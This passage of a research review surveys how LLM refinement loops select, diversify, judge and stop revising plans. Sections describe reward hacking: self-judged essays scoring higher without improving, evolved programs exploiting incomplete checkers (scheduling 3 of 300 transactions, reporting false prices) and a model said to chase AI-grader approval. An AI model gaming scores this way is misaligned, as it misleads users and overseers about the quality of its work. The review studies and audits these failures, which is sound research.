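Showing only the best candidate can increase total token use. *AReaL-TIK* (2026) describes a system that speeds up programs for graphics chips. When the model was shown only the current best program and its latest test record, it still made the program 2.50 times as fast, close to the complete system's result. But it used 10 million tokens, compared with 7 million for the complete system, presumably because it repeated failed experiments it was no longer shown.

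*Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing and tuning machine-learning methods. The best prompt combined a set of strong earlier results with the series of changes that had led to the current one. It ranked ahead of prompts containing the whole history, the 20 best results, or either part alone. The paper suggests that this is because a list of good solutions leaves out the directions that failed.

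In *A General LLM Framework for Query Refinement* (2026), a model adjusts database queries until their results meet a set of requirements. In four tests, it succeeded 45% to 90% of the time with the full record of the conversation, and 95% to 100% of the time with a summary and a list of the best candidates instead. Because the summary and the list were added together, either could be responsible for the improvement.

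None of these studies used itineraries or schedules written in ordinary language. For those, a reasonable starting point would be to show the model the best plan so far, the feedback on it and a short list of what has already failed.

### Whether to accept only improvements

A greedy loop replaces its best plan only when a revision scores higher. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, March 2026) tested whether occasionally accepting a worse revision helps. (This is not the Li who proposed the error depth hypothesis.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote rules for diagnosing breast tumours in one task and chose settings for training models in the other three, with three runs of each set-up.

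The alternative to the greedy rule was simulated annealing, an older search method. It accepts a version whose score is lower by d with probability

e^(−d/τ)

where τ shrinks by 30% each round, so the search gradually becomes stricter. On the tumour task, a revision that misjudged one more of the 114 validation cases had an 85% chance of acceptance in round 1. The chance would fall to about 51% by round 5 and 2% by round 10.

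Accepting worse versions did not help. The greedy loop's rules were right on 95.9% of test cases on average, compared with 94.1% for annealing, a difference of about two patients in 114. In predicting incomes from census data, the two methods scored almost the same (0.9314 and 0.9313, where 1 is perfect), but annealing tested about 28 versions and the greedy loop about 13.

The first round brought most of the gain on every task. When Claude tuned the training of a small language model, round 1 raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points, round 2 added 0.3 to 0.5, and later rounds added nothing. Claude probably knew good settings already. On an image-recognition task, two of the three runs ended with identical values for all 16 settings.

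These results support starting with a simple greedy loop, but they are weak evidence that the acceptance rule never matters. Li estimates that three runs are too few to detect differences smaller than about 0.005, and the total improvement on the census task was less than 0.002. Xu and colleagues' test of starting from the best program was also inconclusive.

A strict greedy rule did do worse in the experiments with graphics-chip programs. When every change had to start from the current best version, token use rose from 7 million to 13 million and the final speedup was smaller. Accepting or keeping a worse version should matter most when a better approach performs poorly at first. On Li's tasks, the first approach seems to have been a good one.

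Li's study also shows that a list of the best solutions cannot replace detailed feedback. In one version, the model saw only the ten best earlier settings and their scores. In all three runs, it gave the two income groups almost equal weight, although one group was three times as large as the other. In the greedy loop with diagnostic reports, the model consistently found the imbalance and corrected for it.

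### How chains of revisions lose variety

A chain of revisions can keep changing the text long after it has stopped producing new ideas. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, over 12 turns on 50 scientific-idea tasks, 50 coding tasks and 50 mathematics tasks. After the first turn, the model saw only its previous output and an instruction, such as a request to improve it.

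The researchers counted a phrase of two or three words as new if it had not appeared earlier in the conversation. When the models were told to make an idea more novel and surprising, 84% of Claude's phrases were still new at turn 12, compared with less than 9% of Llama's. Llama's final answers were also more than 16 times as long as its first ones. The instruction made ideas more original in the early turns but less feasible in later ones.

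Code settled down sooner, with the models making a large change at turn 2 and then mostly keeping the same solution and adding to it. Under vague instructions, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. Success rates often fell from their peak at turn 1 to almost zero by turn 4. Much of that fall may have happened because the set-up no longer showed the model the task. A loop that restates the task and keeps the best program would avoid most of the fall.

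Mathematical solutions changed least. Asking for more detail on each step led to final success rates of 74% to 82% for three of the models, while asking for an alternative method often left accuracy below 20%. The 82% is hard to believe, because it was for Llama, a small 2024 model, on problems rated above 7 out of 10 for difficulty. A Gemini model did the grading and may have scored long answers too highly.

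Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, measured how soon a loop stops exploring. They grouped answers by meaning and called a group an attractor if the loop had less than a 10% chance of leaving it at the next step. Across 27 combinations of model, loop and question set, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor within four steps.

Settling on one answer is fine if the answer is right. On a question about the diagonals of a polygon with 1,001 sides, one run began with the correct answer and kept it. A second run made a different error in each of its first three answers, then repeated the same false argument from the fourth onwards. The researchers estimate that at least 7.7% of attractors were avoidable traps of this kind. Their loops had no outside checker, so the model got no feedback that it was stuck on a wrong answer.

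### Different details within one approach

A checker doesn't remove the problem. *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (Ran, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) studies searches with exact scores for designing molecules, choosing which points of a network to monitor, and speeding up programs for graphics chips. It distinguishes a candidate from its principle, the design idea it shares with other candidates. In the trip example, starting in Lisbon is a principle and each set of dates is a candidate.

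To count the principles in use, the researchers used an effective number:

exp(−sum over principles of share × ln(share))

If 50 molecules have two cores among them, and 49 share the same one, the effective number of cores is about 1.1. It would be 2 if each core appeared in 25 molecules.

With four main models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, the effective number of molecular cores among the best 50 molecules fell from around 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6, though the molecules still differed considerably in their other parts. The contrast was even sharper in the graphics-chip programs. For three of the models, the ten fastest programs in a run had quite different code, but nearly all divided up the calculation in the same way.

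Ran and colleagues looked for three signs that narrowing had done harm: a large gap to a known solution, few principles in use, and little progress during at least the last 30% of the budget. Of 161 runs, 55.3% showed all three signs, and another 23% had the gap but weaker evidence of the other two. The exact share depends on the cut-offs. On the graphics-chip problems, requiring a plateau of 20% of the budget instead of 50% raised the number of affected runs from 36 to 55 out of 82.

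Narrowing is harmless when the search settles on a good approach. On a small network where the researchers could test every possible choice, searches narrowed but still came within about 5% of the optimum on average.

A likely reason for the harmful cases is that a better approach often looks worse at first. The approach used by human experts appeared partway through 18 of the graphics-chip searches. Its first version was slower than the current best program in 16 of them, but in 11 it eventually produced the fastest program of the run. Searches generally made few further attempts at an approach whose first version was slow. A prompt that shows only the best program would encourage this, though the evidence is only correlational.

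### Telling the model to try something different

The easiest remedy is to add a warning to the prompt. On the graphics-chip problems, Ran and colleagues told the model that its search might have settled too early on one way of dividing the calculation, and encouraged it to explore a fundamentally different one. With this warning from the start, 28 of 48 runs ended with a program more than 5% faster than the matching run without it, and 12 ended with a clearly slower one. The average gain in speed was about 17%, which is useful, but many of the searches had produced programs less than half as fast as the expert program.

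When the warning came only after the search had narrowed, less of the budget remained. Of these 41 runs, 12 improved clearly, and the average gain was 11%.

Naming a better approach had much more varied effects. On the molecule task, describing the idea behind the best known molecules raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score from 3.998 to 4.699, the best known score, which it reached in all five runs. Qwen3.5-35B did slightly worse with the same hint than without it. On the graphics-chip problems, naming the expert approach at the start made the final programs about 17% slower on average, because models often adopted the approach but couldn't write a fast version of it.

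Other tests of asking for variety are less encouraging. Li had three copies of Claude work on the census task in parallel and told them to search different regions. They tested about 33 versions, while the greedy loop tested 13, and reached the same score. The copies converged on similar settings despite their instructions.

Rance and colleagues tried tree-of-thoughts, which prompts a model to propose several different approaches and then rates them. Sixty answers per puzzle generated this way included a correct one for 78.0% of a set of game puzzles, compared with 79.0% for sixty independent samples from the same model.

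None of these experiments isolates the effect of asking for different candidates within a single step. That would require comparing two loops with the same K, best plan and feedback, where only one loop requires the K candidates to differ. The wording of the requirement would probably matter. A model could meet a vague request for five different trips by changing only the restaurants, but it would have to change its approach if asked for five different orders of cities.

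### Higher temperature and several models

Ran and colleagues also tested broader remedies on the molecule task. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The best molecule known scores 4.699.

| Search | Distinct molecules | Effective number of cores at the end | Best score, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 1.9 | 4.028 |
| One proposal in ten ignores earlier molecules | 26% | 2.4 | 4.048 |
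| Higher temperature (1.3) | 40% | 1.8 | 4.086 |
| Web search | 30% | 4.7 | 4.108 |
| Two models | 64% | 1.3 | 4.165 |
| Two models, one trained during the search | 66% | 1.7 | 4.288 |

The remedies that produced the most distinct molecules still ended with one or two cores. Of the 65 runs with these remedies, 35 showed all three signs of harmful narrowing and 13 showed weaker evidence of it. Only four runs scored above 4.6.

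The gain from a higher temperature is smaller than it appears in the table, because that row leaves out Claude, which didn't support the setting. The other three models averaged 4.045 without the higher temperature. Most of the remaining gain came from GPT-5.4, whose results varied widely between runs. Rance and colleagues likewise found that neither raising the temperature nor rephrasing the question at every step made a meaningful difference to coverage.

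The advantage of using two models is also doubtful. The pair was GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the ordinary searches used four other models. GPT-4o alone averaged 4.190, slightly more than the pair. The last row did best, but it also adds training, which has effects beyond increasing variety.

Rance and colleagues report the strongest case for mixing models. Their loop chose at random among GPT-OSS 120B and two much weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B, at each call. The share of runs that entered an attractor within four steps fell from 53.0% to 31.8%. In a loop that repeatedly combines several earlier answers, coverage on 400 olympiad questions rose from 80.0% to 87.2%, compared with 82.8% for independent draws from GPT-OSS 120B.

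One example suggests how weak models can help. GPT-OSS kept giving the same wrong answer to a question about functions, and Gemma gave a worse answer based on a different idea. When GPT-OSS had to reconcile the two, it found an inconsistency in its own argument and reached the right answer two steps later.

Mixing also made the loop more likely to discard right answers, so its final accuracy was lower than with GPT-OSS alone. The researchers then gradually reduced the use of the weak models during the run, and this version beat GPT-OSS alone by 2.2 percentage points on the olympiad questions. With an exact checker, the mixture should be enough without this reduction, because the loop can stop as soon as it finds a right answer.

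Li's results show that a second model doesn't always help. On the census task, Claude scored 0.9312 when it had to adopt suggestions from OpenAI's Codex, practically the same as without them. If both models already favour the same good region, the second has little to add.

### Removing duplicates, separating populations and restarting

Repeated candidates are common enough to be worth filtering out. Among the last 1,000 molecules proposed in each run, only 7% to 39% were distinct, depending on the model. Jiang and colleagues got better results by discarding answers that had already failed than by adding randomness. Mind Evolution also removes duplicate plans, but Lee and colleagues did not test it without this step.

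A filter that compares wording would miss the narrowing that Ran and colleagues describe, because their programs looked different but worked the same way. Comparing structures can also mislead. The search method PiEvo ended with an effective number of about 31 molecular cores, but in one of its runs 90% of the late proposals followed a single idea, building molecules around large rings, and that run stalled at 3.898. For trip plans, a filter could compare the order of the cities and ignore the restaurants.

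Separate populations, called islands, keep one strong plan from taking over the whole search. Mind Evolution solved 87.5% of ten-city trips with four islands and 77.4% with a single population, under a limit of 800 plans in both cases. If there were about 40 such trips, the difference is only about four trips.

Apart from any effect on variety, the islands may also have helped by allowing more revisions in sequence. They run in turn and pass on their best plans, so a good plan can go through several rounds of improvement in one generation. In a single population, all 20 conversations start from the same stock of plans. The version with islands therefore had up to four times as many sequential turns.

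Mind Evolution's other safeguard is in how it refills its weakest islands. The model looks at the top 15 plans and picks five good ones that differ substantially, because the five highest-scoring plans could be near-copies of one itinerary. This raised success on TravelPlanner from 91.1% to 95.6%, or from 164 to 172 of 180 tasks. The gain is plausible, but a difference of eight tasks could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues did not report how varied the plans were in either experiment.

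Restarting is the most direct way to move away from the best plan so far, but the new attempt needs time to develop. In the molecule searches, making one proposal in ten from scratch hardly changed the score. Xu and colleagues got much better results by restarting after every six programs. A single new proposal has to compete immediately with a plan improved by many revisions, whereas a restart gives a new approach several steps to catch up.

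A restart is also more useful when the loop got stuck by chance. Rance and colleagues compared pairs of GPT-OSS runs that had both settled in an attractor on the same olympiad question. With Self-Refine, the two runs had settled in different places 47% of the time, so a restart had a real chance of producing a different answer. With the loop that combines several answers, they differed only 12% of the time. When runs keep ending in the same place, switching models or naming a different approach is more likely to help than another restart.

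## Plans scored by a model or by an incomplete checker

The searches for molecules and graphics-chip programs had exact scores. A model usually scores research proposals and charity strategies, and many other plans are scored by a program that checks only some of the requirements. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring plan therefore favours plans that the model or program overrates, as well as good plans.

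### Why selection favours overrated plans

Suppose the true quality of a model's plans averages 50 points, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10. A judge's errors average zero and also have a standard deviation of 10. If both follow a bell curve, best-of-N gives these results on average:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality if 1 plan in 200 exploits a flaw |
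|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 58 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | under 1 |

With ten candidates, the highest-scoring plan scores 22 points above the average plan but is only 11 points better, and the other 11 points are the judge's error. Larger batches produce better winners, but the judge also overrates them by more. The score is therefore still worth using to select a plan, but it becomes less useful as an estimate of that plan's quality as the batch grows.

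The last column adds a rarer and more harmful error. One plan in 200 is worthless but exploits a flaw in the judge and outscores every ordinary plan. A batch of 10 has a 5% chance of containing such a plan, a batch of 100 has a 39% chance, and a batch of 1,000 almost certainly contains one. As the batch grows, the quality of the selected plan therefore rises at first and then collapses.

More steps have a similar effect, because an overrated plan is hard to replace. Suppose the best plan so far has a true quality of 60 and a score of 70. A revision with a true quality of 65 and a score of 65 would be rejected, but one with a true quality of 58 and a score of 73 would replace the plan and go into the next prompt. If the prompt also includes the judge's comments, the model can learn which features raise the score, whether or not they make the plan better.

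Scoring each plan several times and averaging the scores reduces random error. In the example, averaging five independent scores for each of 20 candidates gives a winner with a true quality of about 67. This is almost as good as scoring 100 candidates once each, and the model writes only a fifth as many plans. Model judges do make random errors. In tests by La Malfa and colleagues, grading the same plans again changed the success rate by up to 12 points. But averaging can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, such as a preference for long plans.

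A loop that stops at the first approved plan has the same problem, since every extra round gives the judge another chance to approve a wrong plan, as GPT-4 often did on Blocksworld.

### Essays that scored higher without getting better

Scores can drift away from quality even when the loop doesn't select anything. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, where "reward hacking" means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays written by people, with the same model acting as author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote it.

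Three human graders scored each version using the same written criteria, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay. A separate copy of the judge also scored each version on its own, without the conversation that produced it.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop scored the revised essays much higher than the human graders did. The human scores fell in the last round, except for grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising. The separate copy's scores stayed close to the human ones.

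Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge shared blind spots because they were the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the separate copy was the same model too. The conversation seems to have inflated the scores, perhaps because it showed the judge that the author had followed its advice.

Varying how much of the conversation each role could see gave some support to this. The gap between the judge's scores and the human graders' scores was clear when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. The gap was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds, but with only 23 starting essays, this is weak evidence that giving them different histories solves the problem. It seems safer to score every plan in a new conversation that contains only the task, the criteria and the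 plan.

GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds, so stronger models may be less prone to this problem. However, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges from impression rather than measurement that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

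### What a checklist adds

A checklist breaks one vague judgement into many smaller ones. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists to test revision on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each checklist has about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay correctly identifies the main phenomenon in a passage.

Some of the checklists came from the institutions that set the problems. For most problems, models drafted the checklist questions from a reference answer and the researchers edited them. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 questions and considered 96% of them appropriate.

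A model could revise its answer up to four times, and GPT-4.1 judged which items each version satisfied. Without guidance, the model got no feedback and chose whether to continue revising. With guidance, it was told which items it had failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that satisfied every item.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no guidance | Fifth turn, told the failed items |
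|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Revision without guidance barely changed scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 before rounding. Law was a partial exception, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini gained 5.0. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but Yang and colleagues' tests of newer models on mathematics and programming suggest that unguided revision still changes little.

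DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70% shorter in later turns, which suggests that it did most of its work on the first answer. In the 2025 version of the paper, Lee and colleagues also report that 19.1% of the model's results went from right to wrong between the second and third turns, while 8.1% went from wrong to right. That works out to a damage rate of 43% and a repair rate of 14%. These figures appear to count checklist items and are hard to reconcile with the share of complete answers, which hardly changed between those turns.

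With guidance, several models came close to perfect scores within five turns. GPT-5 did surprisingly badly given its strong first answers. A 10,000-token limit may have cut some of its reasoning short.

Telling a model which checklist items it failed also reveals some of the grading criteria, which could explain part of the gain from guided revision. An experiment that showed models the whole checklist, but not which items they had failed, helps separate the two effects. By the fifth turn, Gemini reached 75.8% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%. For both models, access to the criteria alone accounts for about two thirds or more of the difference between unguided and guided revision. Much of the apparent inability to revise came from not having the grading criteria, as with the unstated rules in TravelPlanner.

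Some criteria are fair to reveal, but others nearly give away the answer. For the trip to Paris, Vienna and Lisbon, "Does the traveller reach the concert on day 2?" is a requirement the traveller could have stated at the start, whereas "Does the trip begin in Vienna?" reveals part of the solution. Most of RefineBench's checklists come from reference answers, so they could contain both kinds of question. The example about a passage's main phenomenon is fairly harmless because the model still has to identify the phenomenon, but a question that stated the result of a calculation would leave the model little to work out.

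Models also tended to fix only what they were told about. When Lee and colleagues revealed half of the checklist items, the models satisfied those but made little progress on the rest. An incomplete checklist may therefore produce a plan that does well on the listed requirements but remains weak elsewhere.

The guided scores may also overstate how good the answers were. The same checklist guided the revisions and measured the results, so a model could raise its score by adding a sentence that GPT-4.1 counted as meeting an item, even if the sentence didn't improve the argument. A stronger test would withhold some of the items during revision or have people grade the final answers.

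### The schedule that left out 99 transactions

Programs that calculate a score exactly can still measure the wrong thing. In the transaction-scheduling task used by Oved and colleagues at IBM, a program has to put 100 database transactions in an order that finishes as soon as possible. It does this for three workloads, or 300 transactions in all. The score is

1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the time the schedule takes to finish. These were the best programs that three search methods found in 40 runs each:

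| Method | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program scored about four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction in each workload and skipping the other 99. The checker tested whether the scheduled transactions formed a valid ordering, but not whether all 100 were included, so a schedule with one transaction passed. OpenEvolve's program exploited the same gap to a lesser extent.

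An incomplete checker for trips might test the flights and hotel bookings but not whether the plan visits every required city. If the trip had to include Paris, Vienna and Lisbon, a plan to spend all eight days in Paris would still pass, and it would be cheaper than any plan that visited all three.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the extreme version. A random sample of the 40 would have had a 5% chance of including at least one of those two with one run, 15% with three and 44% with ten. More runs therefore made it more likely that the winning program was worthless, as in the example of the flawed judge.

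Longer searches can also spread an exploit once it appears in one program. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. A prompt that included only the best programs would have shown the model only programs that used the exploit.

Oved and colleagues reported the problem in their September 2026 paper but kept the faulty programs in so that their results would remain comparable with earlier work. They argue that running many searches has the advantage of exposing such flaws. That holds only if somebody inspects the winning program, because the score alone makes it look like a breakthrough.

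In October, Oved and colleagues published an audit. They went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if its score beat the best score among programs that had already passed a stricter check. This took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. For scheduling, the stricter check counted how many of the 300 transactions the program placed.

Before the audit, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times that of fresh draws with the same number of tokens. After the audit, the ratio was 1.02, slightly below EvoX's, which stayed at 1.04 because its best programs had scheduled everything. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02.

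The audit also covered the other four tasks. The last column gives the number of runs whose best program had the fault, out of those the researchers could check.

| Task | Fault that the scorer accepted | Affected runs |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Transactions left out | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (copying data between data centres) | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | False prices | 2 of 113 |
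| PRISM (placing models on servers) | Only 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | None found | 0 of 120 |

The PRISM programs never affected the published comparison, because a separate test of the success rate had already excluded them. Without that test, all three methods would have returned one of these programs as their best.

The false prices on Cloudcast were the hardest fault to catch. The scorer calculated each plan's cost from prices in the program's own output, so a program could lower that cost by reporting cheaper connections. Re-running the program produced the same false cost, so the researchers had to compare its prices with those of the real network. A travel checker should likewise look up fares itself rather than take them from the plan.

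Circle packing and Heilbronn had no such faults in 240 runs, and their scorers check the submitted solution directly. This suggests that a sound checker can remain reliable under extensive search, although points in a triangle are easier to check than a delivery network. The model may also matter, since none of the 118 winning schedules from Gemini 2.5 Flash left anything out. At GPT-5-mini's rate, however, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

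### Research proposals

There is no quick test of whether a research proposal is worth pursuing, so a loop that revises proposals relies on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time.

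Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. Every other model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, was within the range expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's 60% was only narrowly better than chance.

A loop may need a judge that is considerably better than chance. Suppose a share b of revisions improve a plan, the rest make it worse by the same amount, and the judge is right with probability a. If the loop accepts a revision whenever the judge prefers it, plans improve on average only if

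b × a > (1 − b) × (1 − a)

which simplifies to a > 1 − b. The judge has to be right more often than revisions are harmful. If half of the revisions help, 60% accuracy is enough for slow progress. If only 30% help, a judge with 60% accuracy makes the plan worse over time, while one with 77% accuracy still improves it.

The comparisons in a refinement loop are probably harder than those in the TASTE benchmark. Successive versions of a plan are often similar, whereas TASTE includes only pairs with a clear difference. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time.

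A loop also always compares plans for the same task, and models seem to be especially bad at this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. By subtraction, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but anyone using a model judge could easily try scoring plans with and without the original request.

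Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so a revision loop should run each comparison in both orders.

The test in *TASTE* may underestimate how well people and models can judge proposals with more effort and time to look up earlier work. A commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search.

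Good presentation could easily mislead a judge of research plans. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with papers that researchers published in the same four areas in 2026. In blind ratings, experts scored the models' proposals lower than the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. The models were better at finding the directions a field was pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. Revising the proposals further for a judge that rewards clear writing would mostly improve their presentation, which was already their strongest point.

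Training on real outcomes may improve a model's judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes points in long tasks where a model had to choose between two directions, and labels the better one according to what happened later. A model trained on these choices gave advice that raised another model's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. The paper also cites evidence that judgements of ideas often reverse once people carry them out. The researchers' preferences in TASTE could be wrong in the same way, since nobody has carried out the proposals. For a research plan, a small pilot experiment between revisions may therefore be more useful than another round of comments from a model.

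## Deciding when to stop and which plan to return

Running a loop for too long only wastes budget if the loop scores plans exactly and returns the best one. If it returns the last plan instead, an extra step can also replace a correct plan with a wrong one. The stopping rule therefore matters most when the score is unreliable or missing.

### Six stopping rules

| Stop when | Too early if | Too late if |
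|---|---|---|
| A set number of steps has passed | Revisions are still repairing plans | Revisions now damage more plans than they repair |
| The model approves its own plan | It approves a wrong plan | It keeps rejecting a right one |
| A checker passes the plan | The checker is incomplete, or a valid plan could be shorter or cheaper | The task has no solution |
| Several steps bring no improvement | The next improvement is merely slow to come | The last improvement came long before |
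| A revision returns the plan unchanged | A different prompt could still repair it | Only the wording is still changing |
| The estimated gain from another step is zero or less | The estimate is too low | The estimate is too high |

Stopping after a fixed number of steps takes no account of the plan. It works well enough if a trial run on similar tasks has shown when further steps stop bringing gains. Liu and colleagues' repair loop stopped after three rounds, although each round was still repairing about a fifth of the remaining failures.

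Stopping after several steps without improvement adapts to the task, but bad luck can trigger it too early. Suppose each step has a 20% chance of improving the best plan. Three steps in a row will fail to improve it 51% of the time, even though the fourth is as likely to help as the first. Waiting for ten failed steps reduces that chance to 11%, but every run that can no longer improve then uses ten more steps before stopping. A long wait makes sense when steps take little compute and improvements are rare.

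### When the model decides that it has finished

Models that judge their own work often stop revising almost immediately. Qin and colleagues ran Self-Refine with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, and allowed up to eight rounds per question. On three of their four question sets, the model used only 1.05 to 1.68 rounds on average because the critic usually accepted the first draft. One of those sets consists of very hard exam questions, of which the model got only 48% right in a single attempt, so the critic must have accepted many wrong drafts.

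The researchers also tested a stricter critic, which was prompted to form a fresh view of the question, look for the weakest step and withhold approval until the model had revised its draft at least twice. The table gives the number of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages.

| Questions | One answer | Self-Refine | Self-Refine, told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions (100) | 48 | 53 | 58 |
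| Programming (175) | 135 | 141 | 144 |
| Graduate-level science (198) | 165 | 164 | 169 |
| Picture puzzles (388) | 76 | 83 | 82 |

The persistent version answered 12 more of the 861 questions correctly, a small gain, and the difference was not clearly larger than chance on any single set. The gain could also come from the more sceptical critic rather than the extra rounds, because the researchers changed both together. The evidence that some of the budget was left unused is much stronger than the evidence that using it helps.

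ATLAS, the researchers' own system, compares separately generated answers instead. It requested an average of between 1.85 and 2.79 answers per question and reached the limit of eight on only one of the 861 questions. It answered 462 questions correctly, compared with 453 for the persistent version of Self-Refine. Agreement between separate answers may be a better reason to stop than a critic's approval of one answer, although separate answers can contain the same mistake.

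This kind of decision is hard to control with a prompt. In a version of ATLAS with several models, the researchers wrote three instructions that asked for progressively more evidence before stopping. The strictest led to fewer draws than the middle one on the science questions (2.75 against 3.19), but on the other three sets it led to more draws and raised costs by 50% to 80%.

A model can also stop a search that is still productive. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash planned changes to a program's loops to make the program run faster. A compiler rejected any change that could alter the program's results, timed the rest and reported back to the model. The model could end the search with a command, and tended to do so after a large gain or repeated failures.

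When the model tried to stop, the researchers could tell it to continue. The typical result matched that of a full 30-step search only after they overrode its fifth attempt to stop. Overriding later attempts helped little, because by then the model usually tried about one more idea before trying to stop again. In 2% of cases, it kept trying to stop until the conversation reached its length limit.

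Repeated failure was a poor reason to stop searching on many of these programs. About 64% of the model's proposals were badly formed or would have changed the program's results, so if failures were independent, any three consecutive proposals would all fail about a quarter of the time. But on a few programs, fewer than 5% of proposals worked and the search found almost no speedup, so stopping early would have been sensible.

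The gains from further steps shrank but did not disappear. The typical program ran 1.41 times as fast as the original after one step, 2.15 times after 10, 2.68 times after 30 and 3.06 times after 75. Stopping a run and starting another was sometimes a better use of the same steps. The best of five runs of 15 steps each reached 3.13 times the original speed, slightly more than a single run of 75. With 25 steps in total, though, one run did better than five runs of five (2.58 against 2.39).

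### Why cumulative success cannot fall

Many studies justify further attempts with a cumulative success curve, which shows the share of tasks solved at any attempt so far. Dixit (2026), in *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics*, gives an example from image editing. A Gemini model planned a series of edits, such as finding the smallest object in a photograph and blurring it, and software tools carried them out. A second Gemini model compared the pictures before and after. If it rejected the result, the planner received its old plan and the reason for the failure, then tried again, up to a total of five attempts. The test covered ten kinds of task, with 200 images each.

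The last column of the table is calculated from the success rates. It shows how many extra attempts the agent made for each extra task it solved.

| Attempt | Cumulative success | Attempts per extra success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 62% | – |
| 2 | about 70% | 5 |
| 3 | about 75% | 6 |
| 4 and 5 | about 79% | 12 |

After the third attempt, new plans mostly reused the earlier sequence of tools with small changes. Stopping at three would have kept most of the gain. The last two attempts were worthwhile only if solving a task is worth about twelve attempts.

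The curve cannot fall, because the loop stops working on a task once the verifier approves a result and counts that task as a success from then on. Later attempts can only add successes, so the curve would rise even if revising a plan were no better than drawing a fresh one, or if the verifier approved some wrong results.

Dixit acknowledges that the study covers one agent, relies on a model as verifier and leaves out runs in which a tool failed. The paper's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It says later attempts corrected only 25% to 33% of the tasks that had failed at first, which would put the final success rate at 72% to 75%, not the reported 79%. The finding that improvement slows is more credible than the exact success rate.

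### Estimating the gain from another revision

In VRR-Stop, a method from July 2026, Wu and colleagues try to predict whether the next revision will help. They assume that the verifier makes mistakes and that revisions can do damage. The method needs five numbers for each model and kind of task: the share of first plans that are right, the repair rate α, the damage rate β, the chance ρ₀ that the verifier approves a wrong plan, and the chance ρ₁ that it rejects a right one. The researchers estimate α and β from up to 300 revisions whose results they marked right or wrong, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ from the pattern of repeated verdicts.

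The loop then works as follows:

1. The verifier judges the current plan eight times. Let S be the number of approvals.
2. The program updates its belief b, the probability that the plan is right.
3. It compares b with the break-even point, α/(α + β). If b is at or above it, the loop stops and returns the plan.
4. Otherwise the model revises the plan. The starting belief for the new plan is b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α, and the loop returns to step 1, with at most five revisions.

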